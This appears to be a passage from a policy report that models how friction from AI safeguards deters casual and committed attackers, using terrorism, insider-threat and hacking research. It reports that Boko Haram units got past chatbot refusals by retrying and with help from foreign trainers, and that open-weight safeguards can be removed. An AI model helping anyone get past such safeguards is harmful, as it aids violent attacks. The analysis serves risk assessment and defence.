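The example also shows why average persistence isn't enough to judge a safeguard. The hundred attackers last about 30 hours on average. If they were a single group with exponentially distributed persistence and that same average, about 71 of them would finish the 10-hour task and almost none would finish the 200-hour one. Five hours of friction would cut completions of the short task by 15%, instead of the 46% in the example. A developer who knew only the average would greatly underestimate both the safeguard's effect on casual attackers and the number of people willing to do the long task. Anterola and colleagues' model of cyberattacks has a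 similar limitation. It multiplies the chances of getting through successive phases of an attack but doesn't vary those chances by type of attacker, so it can't show how friction changes the mix of attackers.

If two weeks means about 80 hours of work, the two-week definition of an attempt would include only around four of the hundred starters, all of them committed. Someone applying the model of Clymer and colleagues to this population would therefore conclude that five hours of friction has almost no effect, which is correct for the 200-hour task but badly wrong for the 10-hour one.

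The exponential curve is a simplification, and people are unlikely to quit so regularly. They may be most likely to stop at the first obstacle, or may refuse to stop once they have put in a month of work. The timing of the five hours of friction also probably matters in practice, though it makes no difference in the example. The 63% is therefore only illustrative. The broader result, that a few hours of friction matter to people with only a few hours of patience, doesn't depend on the exact curve.

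### When committed attackers do most of the harm

Counting completions treats all successful attacks as equal, but a long, difficult project may kill thousands of people while a quick one may only deface a website. Suppose that a hundred people with the same mix of persistence start each task, and that each completion of the 10-hour task does one unit of harm while each completion of the 200-hour task does 1,000. AI has shortened only the 10-hour task.

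Before the developer adds friction, the short task causes about 18 units of harm and the long task about 3,352. Adding five hours of friction to both reduces these to about 10 and 3,318. The number of successful attacks falls by 39%, but total harm falls by only about 1%. Most of that reduction comes from the long task, where the friction lowers the expected number of successful attackers by about 0.03. If committed attackers account for nearly all of the expected harm, a safeguard that mainly deters casual ones hardly reduces the total.

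The result depends on how much more harm the long task does than the short one. If it did only ten times as much, the same friction would remove about 17% of the total harm. The objection is therefore strong for pandemics and other catastrophes, and much weaker for fraud or harassment, where many small attacks can cause most of the damage.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, reach a similar conclusion about biological attacks from a different starting point. They describe an attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which the attacker must complete. Attackers differ in "power", meaning what they can do, and weak attackers greatly outnumber powerful ones. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. In this model, if an attack happens, the person or group behind it is probably powerful, even though powerful attackers are rare.

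This happens because the probabilities of completing each step multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 weak attackers for every strong one, and that a weak attacker completes each step half of the time while a strong one does so 95% of the time. With ten steps, the 100 weak attackers together produce about 0.1 successes on average, and the strong attacker about 0.6. With three steps, the weak attackers produce 12.5 and the strong one about 0.9. A success is more likely to come from the strong attacker only when the chain has more than seven steps.

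Persistence works the same way in the example with casual and committed attackers, where each hour acts as a step. A casual attacker has about an 82% chance of continuing through any given hour, and a committed one about a 99.8% chance. Every casual attacker gives up within two hundred hours, but some are still going after ten.

If long chains favour capable attackers, developers may also learn more from testing uplift for experts than for novices. An expert knows what to ask an AI system and can recognise a wrong answer, so a better model will probably help experts before it helps beginners. Someone who has most of the skills may need help with only one difficult step. By the time a model helps novices complete a whole project in a trial, it may have been useful to experts for a long while. Years of training also suggest some capacity for sustained work, although expertise isn't the same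 as persistence.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain paper, make a related complaint in an article that almauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. They think the field's attention to a lone attacker with a virus has left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". These organizations can replace a member who loses interest, so they depend less on any one person's patience.

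Committed attackers may also avoid the friction altogether. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the release of AI systems that anyone can download and modify. In that model, built-in safeguards deter some opportunistic attackers but have no effect on sophisticated ones, who can remove them. For these attackers the added effort F is close to zero, so friction would achieve less than the 1% in the worked example. Commey also counts the burden safeguards place on legitimate users, which a developer has to weigh against any benefit.

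### When AI shortens the dangerous task

The objection depends on the most harmful task staying long, but AI may shorten it. If AI cut the 200-hour task in the example to 10 hours, and the task still did 1,000 times the harm, about 17.8 people would complete it instead of 3.4. Most of them would be casual attackers, so five hours of friction would remove 46% of the harm from that task.

Sandberg and Nelson's model also supports this reply. As the number of necessary steps falls, weaker attackers can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source of an attack. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* makes the stronger claim that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology is difficult, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. On that view, most of the future risk comes from attackers with few resources,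 which makes obstacles aimed at them more valuable.

In the worked example, however, AI has to shorten the 200-hour task to less than about 15 hours before casual finishers outnumber committed ones. Five hours of friction still reduces completions by only 1% if AI cuts the task to 50 hours, and by about 8% if it cuts the task to 25. A developer could therefore see large time savings in a trial and still be right to worry mainly about committed attackers.

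Shortening some steps may not be enough either. Sandberg and Nelson find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who succeeds. If AI cuts a month of reading to an afternoon but doesn't shorten a month of laboratory work, people who are only willing to work for an afternoon still won't finish.

Computer hacking comes closest to the drastic case. AISI built a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 an Anthropic model became the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 tries. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling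 every 4.7 months, and the next models it tested exceeded that trend.

Those networks had no active defenders, so AISI built harder ones. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, including all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. Constantin (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time in its headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show how little effort an attack might take if the safeguards failed or an attacker got past them.

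The uplift model should also count the time a person spends on the task, not the time the computer runs. Someone who starts an agent and comes back five hours later has spent only a few minutes of effort, and those minutes are what a casual attacker might be unwilling to spend. In the worked example, if AI turned a 20-hour task into one hour of supervision, the number of people who finished would rise from about 6.5 to 83. Five hours of friction would then cut that number by about 60%, provided that the attacker couldn't hand the extra work to the agent too.

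Laboratory work has changed far less. In Active Site's trial, people with AI learned to grow cells sooner than people without it, but most of them still needed weeks. Even if AI saved a third of the time on the 200-hour task, about 133 hours would remain, far more than any casual attacker would put in. Newer models may save more, but somebody still has to do the bench work. For biological attacks of this kind, the objection that committed attackers cause most of the harm still looks right.

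Righetti's estimates for lone attackers who try to cause an epidemic suggest how AI could change the mix of attackers. They cover the number of people with each level of training, the share who could make a virus and the share who would try. Multiplying these together gives the expected number of attempts by capable people. Before AI makes a difference, people with PhDs in laboratory biology account for about half of these attempts. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the PhDs' share would fall to about a tenth, and most of the rest would come from people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. Part of the shift comes from Righetti's assumption that AI leads more people to try. The estimates are based largely on judgement. They also classify people by training, so they don't show how many of the new attackers would be patient.

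Even where AI makes a dangerous task short, friction only partly offsets the uplift. In the worked example, 9.6 people complete the shortened task despite five hours of friction, nearly three times the 3.4 who completed the original 200-hour version. Bringing the number back down to 3.4 would take about 190 hours of friction, as much time as the AI saved. The casual attackers drop out within the first 20 of those hours, and the remaining 170 only slow down the committed ones.

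## Terrorists and mass attackers: motives, planning time and abandoned plots

The threat experts who estimate persistence for the uplift model have to rely on research about people who planned violence. Some researchers study why people become terrorists. Others reconstruct what attackers did in the weeks before they acted, and a few have asked people why they dropped their plans.

The evidence suggests that most efforts stop early and that a few, mostly by organisations, last for years. It also suggests that many attackers want to do harm for much longer than they pursue any one method. Someone who abandons a difficult weapon after a week may still attack with a knife, so experts can't take the distribution of how long attackers persist with one kind of attack and apply it to another.

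### What each motive predicts

Researchers disagree about what terrorists want, and their theories predict different responses when a plan meets an obstacle.

The political scientist Martha Crenshaw, in *The Causes of Terrorism* (1981) and later work, treats terrorism as a strategy that an organisation chooses because it expects violence to serve its political aims better than the alternatives would. When one plan becomes harder to carry out, such an organisation compares its options again. It may pick a less protected target or another weapon, as some groups did after airports began screening passengers, or it may wait. We would expect it to keep its aim but readily change its plan. If a chatbot refused to help, the organisation would then lose only the advantage the chatbot had over the next best source of advice.

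Max Abrahms disputes this account in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008). He points out that terrorist groups rarely achieve their political goals by attacking civilians, yet they carry on for years and often reject compromises that would give them part of what they demand. He argues that people join mainly for the company and solidarity of other members. For such members, a failed plan matters little as long as the group stays together, so the group may survive many failures. It may also spend years discussing an attack that never happens, because the discussion already gives members the company they joined for. A quarrel with friends might end such a member's involvement sooner than a technical setback would.

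In *Fully Committed* (2009), the social psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues start their explanation of attackers' motives with the wish to matter. Humiliation or loss can make this wish urgent, and violence can satisfy it if an ideology presents violence as heroic and other people agree. START InSight, a research group that studies extremism, describes a possible example from Canberra, where police detained a 17-year-old in November 2025 on suspicion of planning attacks. He had reportedly written in a private chat that the plans gave him a sense of purpose while he was depressed.

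Someone looking for significance doesn't need any particular attack to succeed. If a difficult plan stalls, an easier attack or an online boast may satisfy them instead, and a new job or relationship may remove the need. However, a failure can feel like another humiliation and strengthen the motive. Kruglanski's theory allows both outcomes, so a developer can't use it alone to predict whether an obstacle would calm such a person or provoke them.

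These theories fit organisations and their members better than people who act alone. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*, which reviews the research on lone attackers, describes people who usually start with a personal grievance and later find an ideology that explains it. They tend to be older and more isolated than members of groups, and more of them are in psychological distress. They also lack the challenge from peers that even extremist groups sometimes provide. A lone attacker therefore has no comrades to keep him going after a failure or talk him out of the plan. We expect persistence to vary more among lone attackers than among members of an organisation, although nobody seems to have measured this.

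### Time spent planning and preparing

In the FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States Between 2000 and 2013* (2018), Silver, Simons and Craun examined 63 people who had tried to kill others with guns in populated places. Where they could establish the timing, 77% of the attackers had spent a week or more planning, and 46% had spent a week or more preparing, which means taking practical steps such as obtaining weapons.

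The first figure is evidence against the idea that these attackers simply snapped, although nearly a quarter of them planned for less than a week. The second figure matters more for friction, because more than half of the attackers got everything ready within a week. Someone who broods for three months and then buys what he needs in a day has shown that his anger lasts, but he has done very little work and hasn't shown that he would spend 20 tedious hours getting past an obstacle.

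He might have spent those hours if he had needed to. The time an attacker spent planning is only a minimum for how long he was willing to continue. Guns are easy to obtain in much of the United States, so shootings there rarely require much patience. The FBI figures are therefore a poor guide to how the same people would behave if they had to learn laboratory techniques first.

In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 terrorists in the United States and Europe who had planned or carried out attacks alone or in isolated pairs, and who had either been convicted or died in the attempt. They concluded that these attacks were rarely sudden or impulsive. A wide range of activities came first, often including contact with a larger movement.

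Many of these people also told others about their views or plans. In 82% of cases, others knew about the attacker's grievance, and in 79% they knew about the commitment to an extremist ideology. In 64%, the person had told family or friends that he intended to take part in terrorism. This last figure measures *leakage*, an attacker's disclosure of the plan before acting.

The FBI team found leakage, meaning that the attacker had revealed an intention to commit violence, in 56% of its cases. It was much more common among attackers under 18 (seven of eight) than among adults (28 of 55), though the younger group was small.

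All 63 people in the FBI study carried out their attacks, including the 35 who had given away their plans. Leakage therefore does not necessarily show weak commitment, though someone who announces a plan may mostly want attention or half hope that somebody will step in. Leakage is more useful as a warning than as a measure of persistence, because it gives relatives, and perhaps an AI company that refers a case to the police, some time to act.

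### Why people drop the idea

For *Why Radicalization Fails* (2020), Pete Simi and Steven Windisch interviewed about ninety former white supremacists in North America about their lives to find out what had kept them from mass-casualty violence. The interviewees had belonged to a violent movement, and many had been violent themselves. Most researchers instead start with attacks and work backwards.

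The interviewees described five kinds of barrier: the belief that mass killing would damage the cause, a preference for fighting people they could see, conflict inside the group, changes in what people were busy with and how available they were, and moral doubts.

None of the five is mainly a technical difficulty. This may be partly because the accounts come from former extremists, who may prefer to remember a moral doubt rather than a failure of competence. It may also be that most of them never got far enough to meet a technical obstacle. In either case, many people seem to stop for reasons that a developer doesn't control. A safeguard that slows them down could still help by leaving more time for a quarrel or second thoughts, which is also why some places require waiting periods for buying guns.

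The interviews support part of each theory of motive. The belief that mass killing would hurt the cause is a strategic judgement of the kind Crenshaw describes, while quarrels within the group matter most if Abrahms is right about why people join. The preference for fistfights suggests that some members could get what they wanted from violence without a large attack. Fitting one distribution to all of these people would hide that different events make different people stop.

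*Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* (2017), by Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson, compares attacks that succeeded with those that didn't. In this kind of research, a *foiled* plot is one that the authorities stop, and a *failed* plot is one that goes wrong by itself, for example because a device doesn't work. Most of the jihadist plots in the United States in the 2017 study never became completed attacks. Dahl's earlier study of unsuccessful plots, *The Plots that Failed* (2011), credits ordinary police work and tips from the public more than sophisticated intelligence.

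A foiled plot reveals little about when the plotter would have given up. If police arrest someone after six weeks, he persisted for at least that long, but he might have continued for years. Completed attacks have the same limitation, because the attacker stopped only when there was nothing left to do. This is similar to the censoring problem in Active Site's trial. Only abandoned plots show when someone quit, and researchers hear about these least.

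### Aum Shinrikyo and the long tail

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the standard example of a persistent attacker. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues reconstructed its weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), partly from interviews with imprisoned members. In the early 1990s the cult tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents but caused no known deaths. It kept going, put more effort into chemical weapons, and killed about twenty people with the nerve agent sarin in attacks in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

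Aum could keep trying after failures because it was an organisation. It had money, land, members with scientific training and a leader whose prophecies required a catastrophe, and the police were wary of investigating a religious body. A discouraged scientist could not end the programme on his own. A lone attacker who met the same failures would have had to pay for each new attempt himself and find a reason to make it.

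Even Aum, which was as committed as any attacker on record, did less harm because it came under pressure. When it fell under suspicion in early 1995, it destroyed much of its chemical stock, then hurriedly made poor-quality sarin for the subway attack. The uplift model would miss this partial effect because it holds the damage from a successful attack fixed.

Aum is also a rare case. In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (2001), W. Seth Carus reviewed about 180 twentieth-century cases in which somebody had reportedly used, threatened to use or taken an interest in biological agents. In most of them, he could not confirm that the person ever had an agent. Markus Binder and Gary Ackerman later built a wider database of non-state efforts involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) materials, introduced in *Pick Your POICN* (2021). They classify each incident by how far it went,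 from a plot to use. Very few caused mass casualties, and chemical agents, which are generally easier to obtain, are the most common.

This pattern fits a distribution of persistence with most people near the start and a long, thin tail. It doesn't prove that persistence has that shape, because people who stopped early may have lost interest, but may also have been incompetent, arrested or never serious. Together, Danzig's account and the databases do support the conclusion that experts shouldn't estimate the tail by extrapolating from the many people who stopped early, since the groups at the far end had resources that those people lacked.

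The Islamic State's weapons work is a second example of organised persistence. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes a typical course in which a group's first experiments with a technology go badly, the group improves, and effective use then rises sharply. The Islamic State made its vehicle bombs more lethal through years of trial and error. Their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. An organisation can easily replace a tired recruit, but practical knowledge that few members share is much harder to replace, so the organisation can remain determined while losing the ability to act.

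### Plots in which people used chatbots

Researchers have begun to collect plots that involved AI. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, identified at least eleven in Europe and North America between the start of 2025 and October 2026. In ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova analyse the use of chatbots in twelve violent plots, covering planning and preparation but not propaganda. They open with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

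Other recent cases also involve teenagers. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before he stabbed classmates in May 2025. An 18-year-old who committed a mass shooting at a British Columbia school in February 2026 had also used ChatGPT in ways the province says OpenAI should have reported.

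Young people are involved in nearly half of terrorism investigations in Europe and North America, according to Trindade Pereira's *Youth involved in nearly half of terrorism probes* (2026). Hacker's *Generation Jihad* (2025) cites an overview of Islamist terrorism in Germany which found that suspects aged 18 or younger had planned half of the thwarted plots. In September 2026, ABC News' *EU warns of new menace 25 years after 9/11* reported a European warning about young people online who seek violent thrills.

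Age is a weak substitute for a measure of persistence, although many teenagers may be mainly after a thrill and lose interest quickly when the work becomes dull. The German figure also covers only thwarted plots. If young plotters reveal their plans as often as the FBI's small sample suggests, police will catch a larger share of them, and they will make up a larger share of thwarted plots than of all plots.

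Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, draw on their own database of that year's cases. They found people using AI to learn about weapons and avoiding detection, to refine their tactics in conversation with it, and to picture the attack, for example by generating images of it.

Pictures and manifestos don't make anyone more capable of violence, but they may matter to an attacker who wants significance because they let him enjoy the role before doing any of the difficult work. This could keep him interested for longer, or satisfy him so that he no longer feels a need to attack. Researchers can't tell from the case collections which is more common, since they would probably never hear of someone who generated some images and then lost interest.

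Chatbots also refuse requests about some weapons more often than others. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist use to 27 models. According to DW, the models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. The models therefore refused least often for some of the weapons that an impulsive attacker could most easily use. This may matter little for knives, because few people need a chatbot's help to use one as a weapon.

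Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of the information anyway. He worries more about people who "previously lacked time, resources or ability" and can now get further, faster. These people are the casual group in the worked example. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't necessarily expect more attacks overall or more successful ones. The twelve plots in ICCT's analysis are too few to show which of them is right, and counting plots that involved AI can't show how many of the plotters would have gone ahead without it.

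Organised cells use chatbots too. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Juelich (2026), *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. In northeast Nigeria, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions. She held 57 face-to-face interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026.

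Both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line, according to *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, HSToday's summary of the study. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. They passed questions to commanders or to the unit, whose members asked the AI and sent back the answers. The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. Members of the faction aligned with the Islamic State said foreign operatives had repeatedly come to train them between 2023 and 2025, and that one session had brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters.

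The former Boko Haram members said that chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons or attack planning, but they described the refusals as manageable. Trained users tried again, and when they got stuck they could ask the foreign trainers for help. The effort also continued after an account was blocked. Boko Haram assigned people to this work, so persistence depended less on individual patience than it would for someone acting alone.

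The factions also accepted losses that would have ended almost any individual's attempt. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. Another former fighter gave caution as a reason for using AI, telling Juelich that "trial and error can kill you," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). AI may help such a group more by reducing deaths and wasted materials than by helping it persist, but the uplift model includes only time.

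The ICCT paper concludes from the Cambridge study that terrorist groups can easily get around all of a chatbot's safeguards, which is a stronger claim than the findings support. The factions relied on outside trainers, dedicated equipment and selected staff, and the interviewees described refusals as manageable, which implies some effort. Juelich did not test whether the same approach would work against the latest safeguards or measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, although former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units.

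The best evidence of Boko Haram's persistence comes from 27 interviewees, all of whom had left the group. The AI work apparently continued without them because the group kept the equipment, accounts and training. Experts estimating a persistence distribution for groups should therefore consider how long the organisation would continue, not how long its average member would. Boko Haram evidently persists for years, at least with conventional weapons. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons in the past, but its use of AI remains conventional, and the interviews do not show how long it would persist with a biological project that kept failing.

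### People missing from the data

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who went far enough for someone to notice. The FBI studied completed shootings, and Gill and colleagues studied people who had been convicted or had died. ICCT could include only plots that its researchers had learned of. None of these collections includes the man who asks a chatbot about weapons one evening and gives up when it refuses, although friction probably works best on people like him.

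The earlier worked example, with 95 casual starters (5 hours on average) and five committed ones (500 hours), shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that the task is too long for anyone to finish and that police have the same small chance, h, of discovering a plot in each hour of work. For a group whose mean persistence is m hours, the chance that police discover a plot before the plotter quits is:

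hm / (1 + hm)

If h, the chance that police discover a plot, is 0.1% per hour, they discover about 0.5% of the casual plots and 33% of the committed ones. Committed attackers account for 78% of the known plots, although they are only 5% of the people who started plots. An analyst who took the known plots as a fair sample would conclude that most attackers are very persistent and that friction is nearly useless.

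Leakage can reverse the result. Suppose casual plotters talk so freely that police are ten times as likely to discover them in any given hour.

| Hourly chance of discovery | Casual plots found | Committed plots found | Committed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for both groups | 0.5 | 1.7 | 78% |
| 1% for casual, 0.1% for committed | 4.5 | 1.7 | 27% |

The same hundred people now appear to be mostly casual. Even then, the analyst would see fewer than five of the 95 casual starters and would still greatly overestimate the committed share. To correct the figures, the analyst would need to know how likely police are to discover each kind of plotter. Police records alone can't provide this because they omit the plotters police missed.

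Selection also affects the recorded planning times. An attacker who plans for six months has more chances to be caught or to change his mind than one who plans for a day, so completed attacks may include too few slow plots. Foiled plots tend to include too many, since police have longer to find a slow plot. To estimate persistence, researchers need data on completed attacks, foiled plots and people who stopped without any intervention.

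Simi and Windisch reached some of these people because they recruited former members of a movement and did not require anyone to have planned an attack. But their interviewees had belonged to that movement, often for years, so their sample, too, would have excluded someone who never joined anything and whose whole attempt lasted an evening.

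## Insiders and hackers: grievance, status and boredom

An *insider* is someone who uses access from a current or former job to harm an organisation. Insiders often need less patience than the plotters described earlier, because they already have skills, equipment or passwords that an outsider would have to acquire. Outside hackers lack these advantages, but cheap tools let many of them start quickly. Many gradually stop when the work becomes dull. Researchers know a good deal about why people in both groups start, but much less about when they stop.

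### How an employee becomes an attacker

Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe four things that tend to build up before an insider attacks. The person starts with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. Stress follows, perhaps from a death in the family, debt or a bad appraisal. The person then worries colleagues, for instance by arguing, missing work or breaking security rules. Finally, the employer either ignores the problem or responds so harshly that it makes things worse.

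Shaw and Sellers call this sequence the critical path. They think the four factors accumulate in roughly this order, that very few employees experience all of them, and that good management or other help can still stop a person late in the sequence.

One of their examples shows how long a grievance can last. A company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he began hacking the company. After his capture, he said that the security staff's rude and humiliating treatment had motivated him, though this may have been an excuse.

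The model is weak because its evidence comes mostly from people who attacked and got caught. Many employees drink too much, lose a parent or quarrel with a manager, and nearly all of them do nothing hostile. Shaw and Sellers state flatly that well-adjusted people do not commit such acts, but establishing this would require studying similar employees who never attacked. They also concede that researchers' ability to predict who will attack is "not well established".

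In a later article, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw adds stresses that affect many people at once, such as mergers, redundancies and the COVID-19 pandemic. These make prediction harder still, because one round of redundancies can put hundreds of people under the same strain.

The critical path describes how someone comes to want to do harm, but not how much work they would then put in. An employee who has grown resentful over years may spend only an afternoon taking revenge.

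### Sabotage after trouble at work

The best-known data on insider revenge come from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of computer sabotage between 1996 and 2002 in sectors such as telecommunications, government and banking. The cases came from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files.

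A specific event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of cases. The most common was the end of the insider's employment (47%), followed by a dispute with an employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. However, the researchers excluded insiders who mainly wanted money or information, so the 84% applies to saboteurs, not insiders in general.

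Sixty-two percent of these people planned their attacks, and 47% took visible steps to prepare, such as stealing backup copies. But the time between grievance and attack varied widely. A graphic artist broke into his company's website on the day he learned of his suspension. A software developer attacked three weeks after losing his job, and again a month and a half later. Although both men were angry about their jobs, a two-day obstacle might have stopped the artist and made no difference to the developer.

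Only 43% of the saboteurs in the study still had authorised access when they attacked. Another 26% had left, but their employer had failed to close their access. The remaining 31% got in even though their employer had closed their access.

Closing accounts may still be useful. The sample would not include a former employee who tried an old password, found that it no longer worked and gave up. The 31% shows that some aggrieved people get past this barrier, but researchers would also need to count the people who gave up to learn how many it stops.

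Keeney and colleagues report that 85% of the insiders had not considered how severe the consequences might be. If so, the threat of prison would have deterred few of them unless something reminded them of it at the right moment. But the figure is shaky because the researchers interviewed only one of the insiders. They otherwise relied on case files, employers, police and prosecutors, which are poor sources for what a person was thinking beforehand.

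Later writers have sometimes confused these numbers. Shaw and Sellers report that other people knew something of the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. They credit the figure to a study of the financial sector, but it and its breakdown exactly match those in the 2005 sabotage study. Citing an unpublished analysis, Shaw and Sellers also write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical infrastructure. In the 2005 sample, former staff and contractors made up 59% of the saboteurs, and employers had fired fewer than half of that group.

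### The anthrax letters

The most serious case of a skilled insider is probably the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, sent them alone. He killed himself in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011) reports that a National Research Council panel did not think the science alone proved his guilt. The department also relied on other evidence, including his working hours, emails and behaviour.

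If the department is right, Ivins fits the critical path closely. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, the programme was failing, and critics were attacking his work. The programme revived after the letters. A second panel, ordered by a federal judge to review the case, concluded that he wanted revenge as well as personal and career validation, according to The Washington Times (2011). He had a long history of mental health problems that he did not disclose on medical forms, and officials failed to follow up on his troubling behaviour. The panel thought this history should have disqualified him from getting a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reports.

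The attacks also seem to have taken unusually little time. Investigators focused on two periods of about a week, one before each set of letters. Aum Shinrikyo spent years on biological weapons, with far more money and people, and caused no known deaths with them. Ivins already had the material, the laboratory and a skill that very few people in the country shared.

The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues counts only novices who work on an attack for more than two weeks. It would exclude a skilled attacker who needed neither AI nor much time on both criteria. These limits are sensible for a model of what AI adds for beginners, but a developer who used the model to estimate total risk would miss such an attacker.

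In the earlier worked example, suppose that skill and access reduce the 200-hour task to five hours for an impulsive insider who, like the casual attackers, lasts five hours on average. The insider's chance of lasting long enough to finish is exp(−5/5), or about 37%. AI might shorten the task for a novice in the same way.

### Why obstacles for novices miss insiders

Developers often relax their restrictions for verified professionals. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets cyber defenders keep using its models for work that attackers might also want to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes it as the route for riskier dual-use requests. Without such a program, safeguards would hinder the people who most need the help.

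An insider is likely to pass this sort of check. In 2001, Ivins could have given his real name, a government employer and an obvious professional need to work with anthrax. An identity check can confirm that someone is a microbiologist, but it doesn't show whether he is furious with his colleagues. Once the developer has approved the account, the safeguards add almost no effort for the insider (F in the worked example is close to zero), however much they would add for a novice.

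Insiders also need less help, so a refusal hinders them less. An AI system probably adds little in a field where the attacker is already an expert. It could add more when an insider has access but lacks one necessary skill. A developer would find this case hard to spot because the rest of the person's work looks legitimate.

A developer could periodically check whether verified users still hold the jobs that qualified them. This might have caught some of the saboteurs Keeney and colleagues studied, since most had already left their jobs, but not Ivins, who was still employed when the letters were mailed. Supervisors and colleagues are more likely than any AI company to notice a problem with an employee like him, although his employer did not act on what it could see.

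### What hackers want

*Hacker types, motivations and strategies* (Chng, Lu and colleagues, 2022) combines 11 earlier classifications of hackers into one scheme with 13 types and seven motives. The types include novices, students, insiders, professionals, hacktivists (who hack for a political cause) and states. The motives include money, revenge, notoriety, curiosity and ideology.

Chng and colleagues stress that a hacker often has several motives at once, which limits what anyone can predict from a hacker's type. A student who breaks into a school network may want to impress friends, see whether it can be done and get back at a teacher, and each motive could fade at a different time. The scheme also links types to strategies but not to how long people persist. Another review, *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), cautions that gaps and methodological problems in the research may limit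 how firm any conclusions can be.

Some of the more direct evidence about young hackers comes from the British National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), for which officers asked young offenders how they had started. The BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* describes a common route into cybercrime through websites and forums about cheating at or modifying computer games. Money was often not the priority. Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?* gives the main motives as the satisfaction of completing a challenge and the wish to prove oneself to peers. One offender, who went to prison, told officers that hacking "made me popular".

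The National Crime Agency had debriefed only a few people, all of whom had come to its attention, so its findings are rough. It returned to the subject in *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) and judged that the motives were broadly the same. In a typical story, a child is knocked offline during a game by a denial-of-service attack, which is a flood of internet traffic. The child finds out how it happened, learns that anyone can hire a service to do it, and takes revenge on another player. Some of these children don't know that they are breaking the law.

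The agency says most low-level offenders stop after contact with the police or when they leave the social circle that encouraged them. Of 67 young people linked to denial-of-service attacks, eight (12%) went on to more serious computer crime. The agency thinks this small group may be driven mainly by an interest in technology, along with the skills and friendships they gain. The figure covers only people the police had identified and doesn't show how many of the other 59 stopped altogether.

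The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people, mostly under 18, whom police or others had referred to a programme that steers people away from computer crime. By September 2025, six (0.6%) had a proven new offence under Britain's computer misuse law, and 144 (13.8%) had a proven new offence of any kind.

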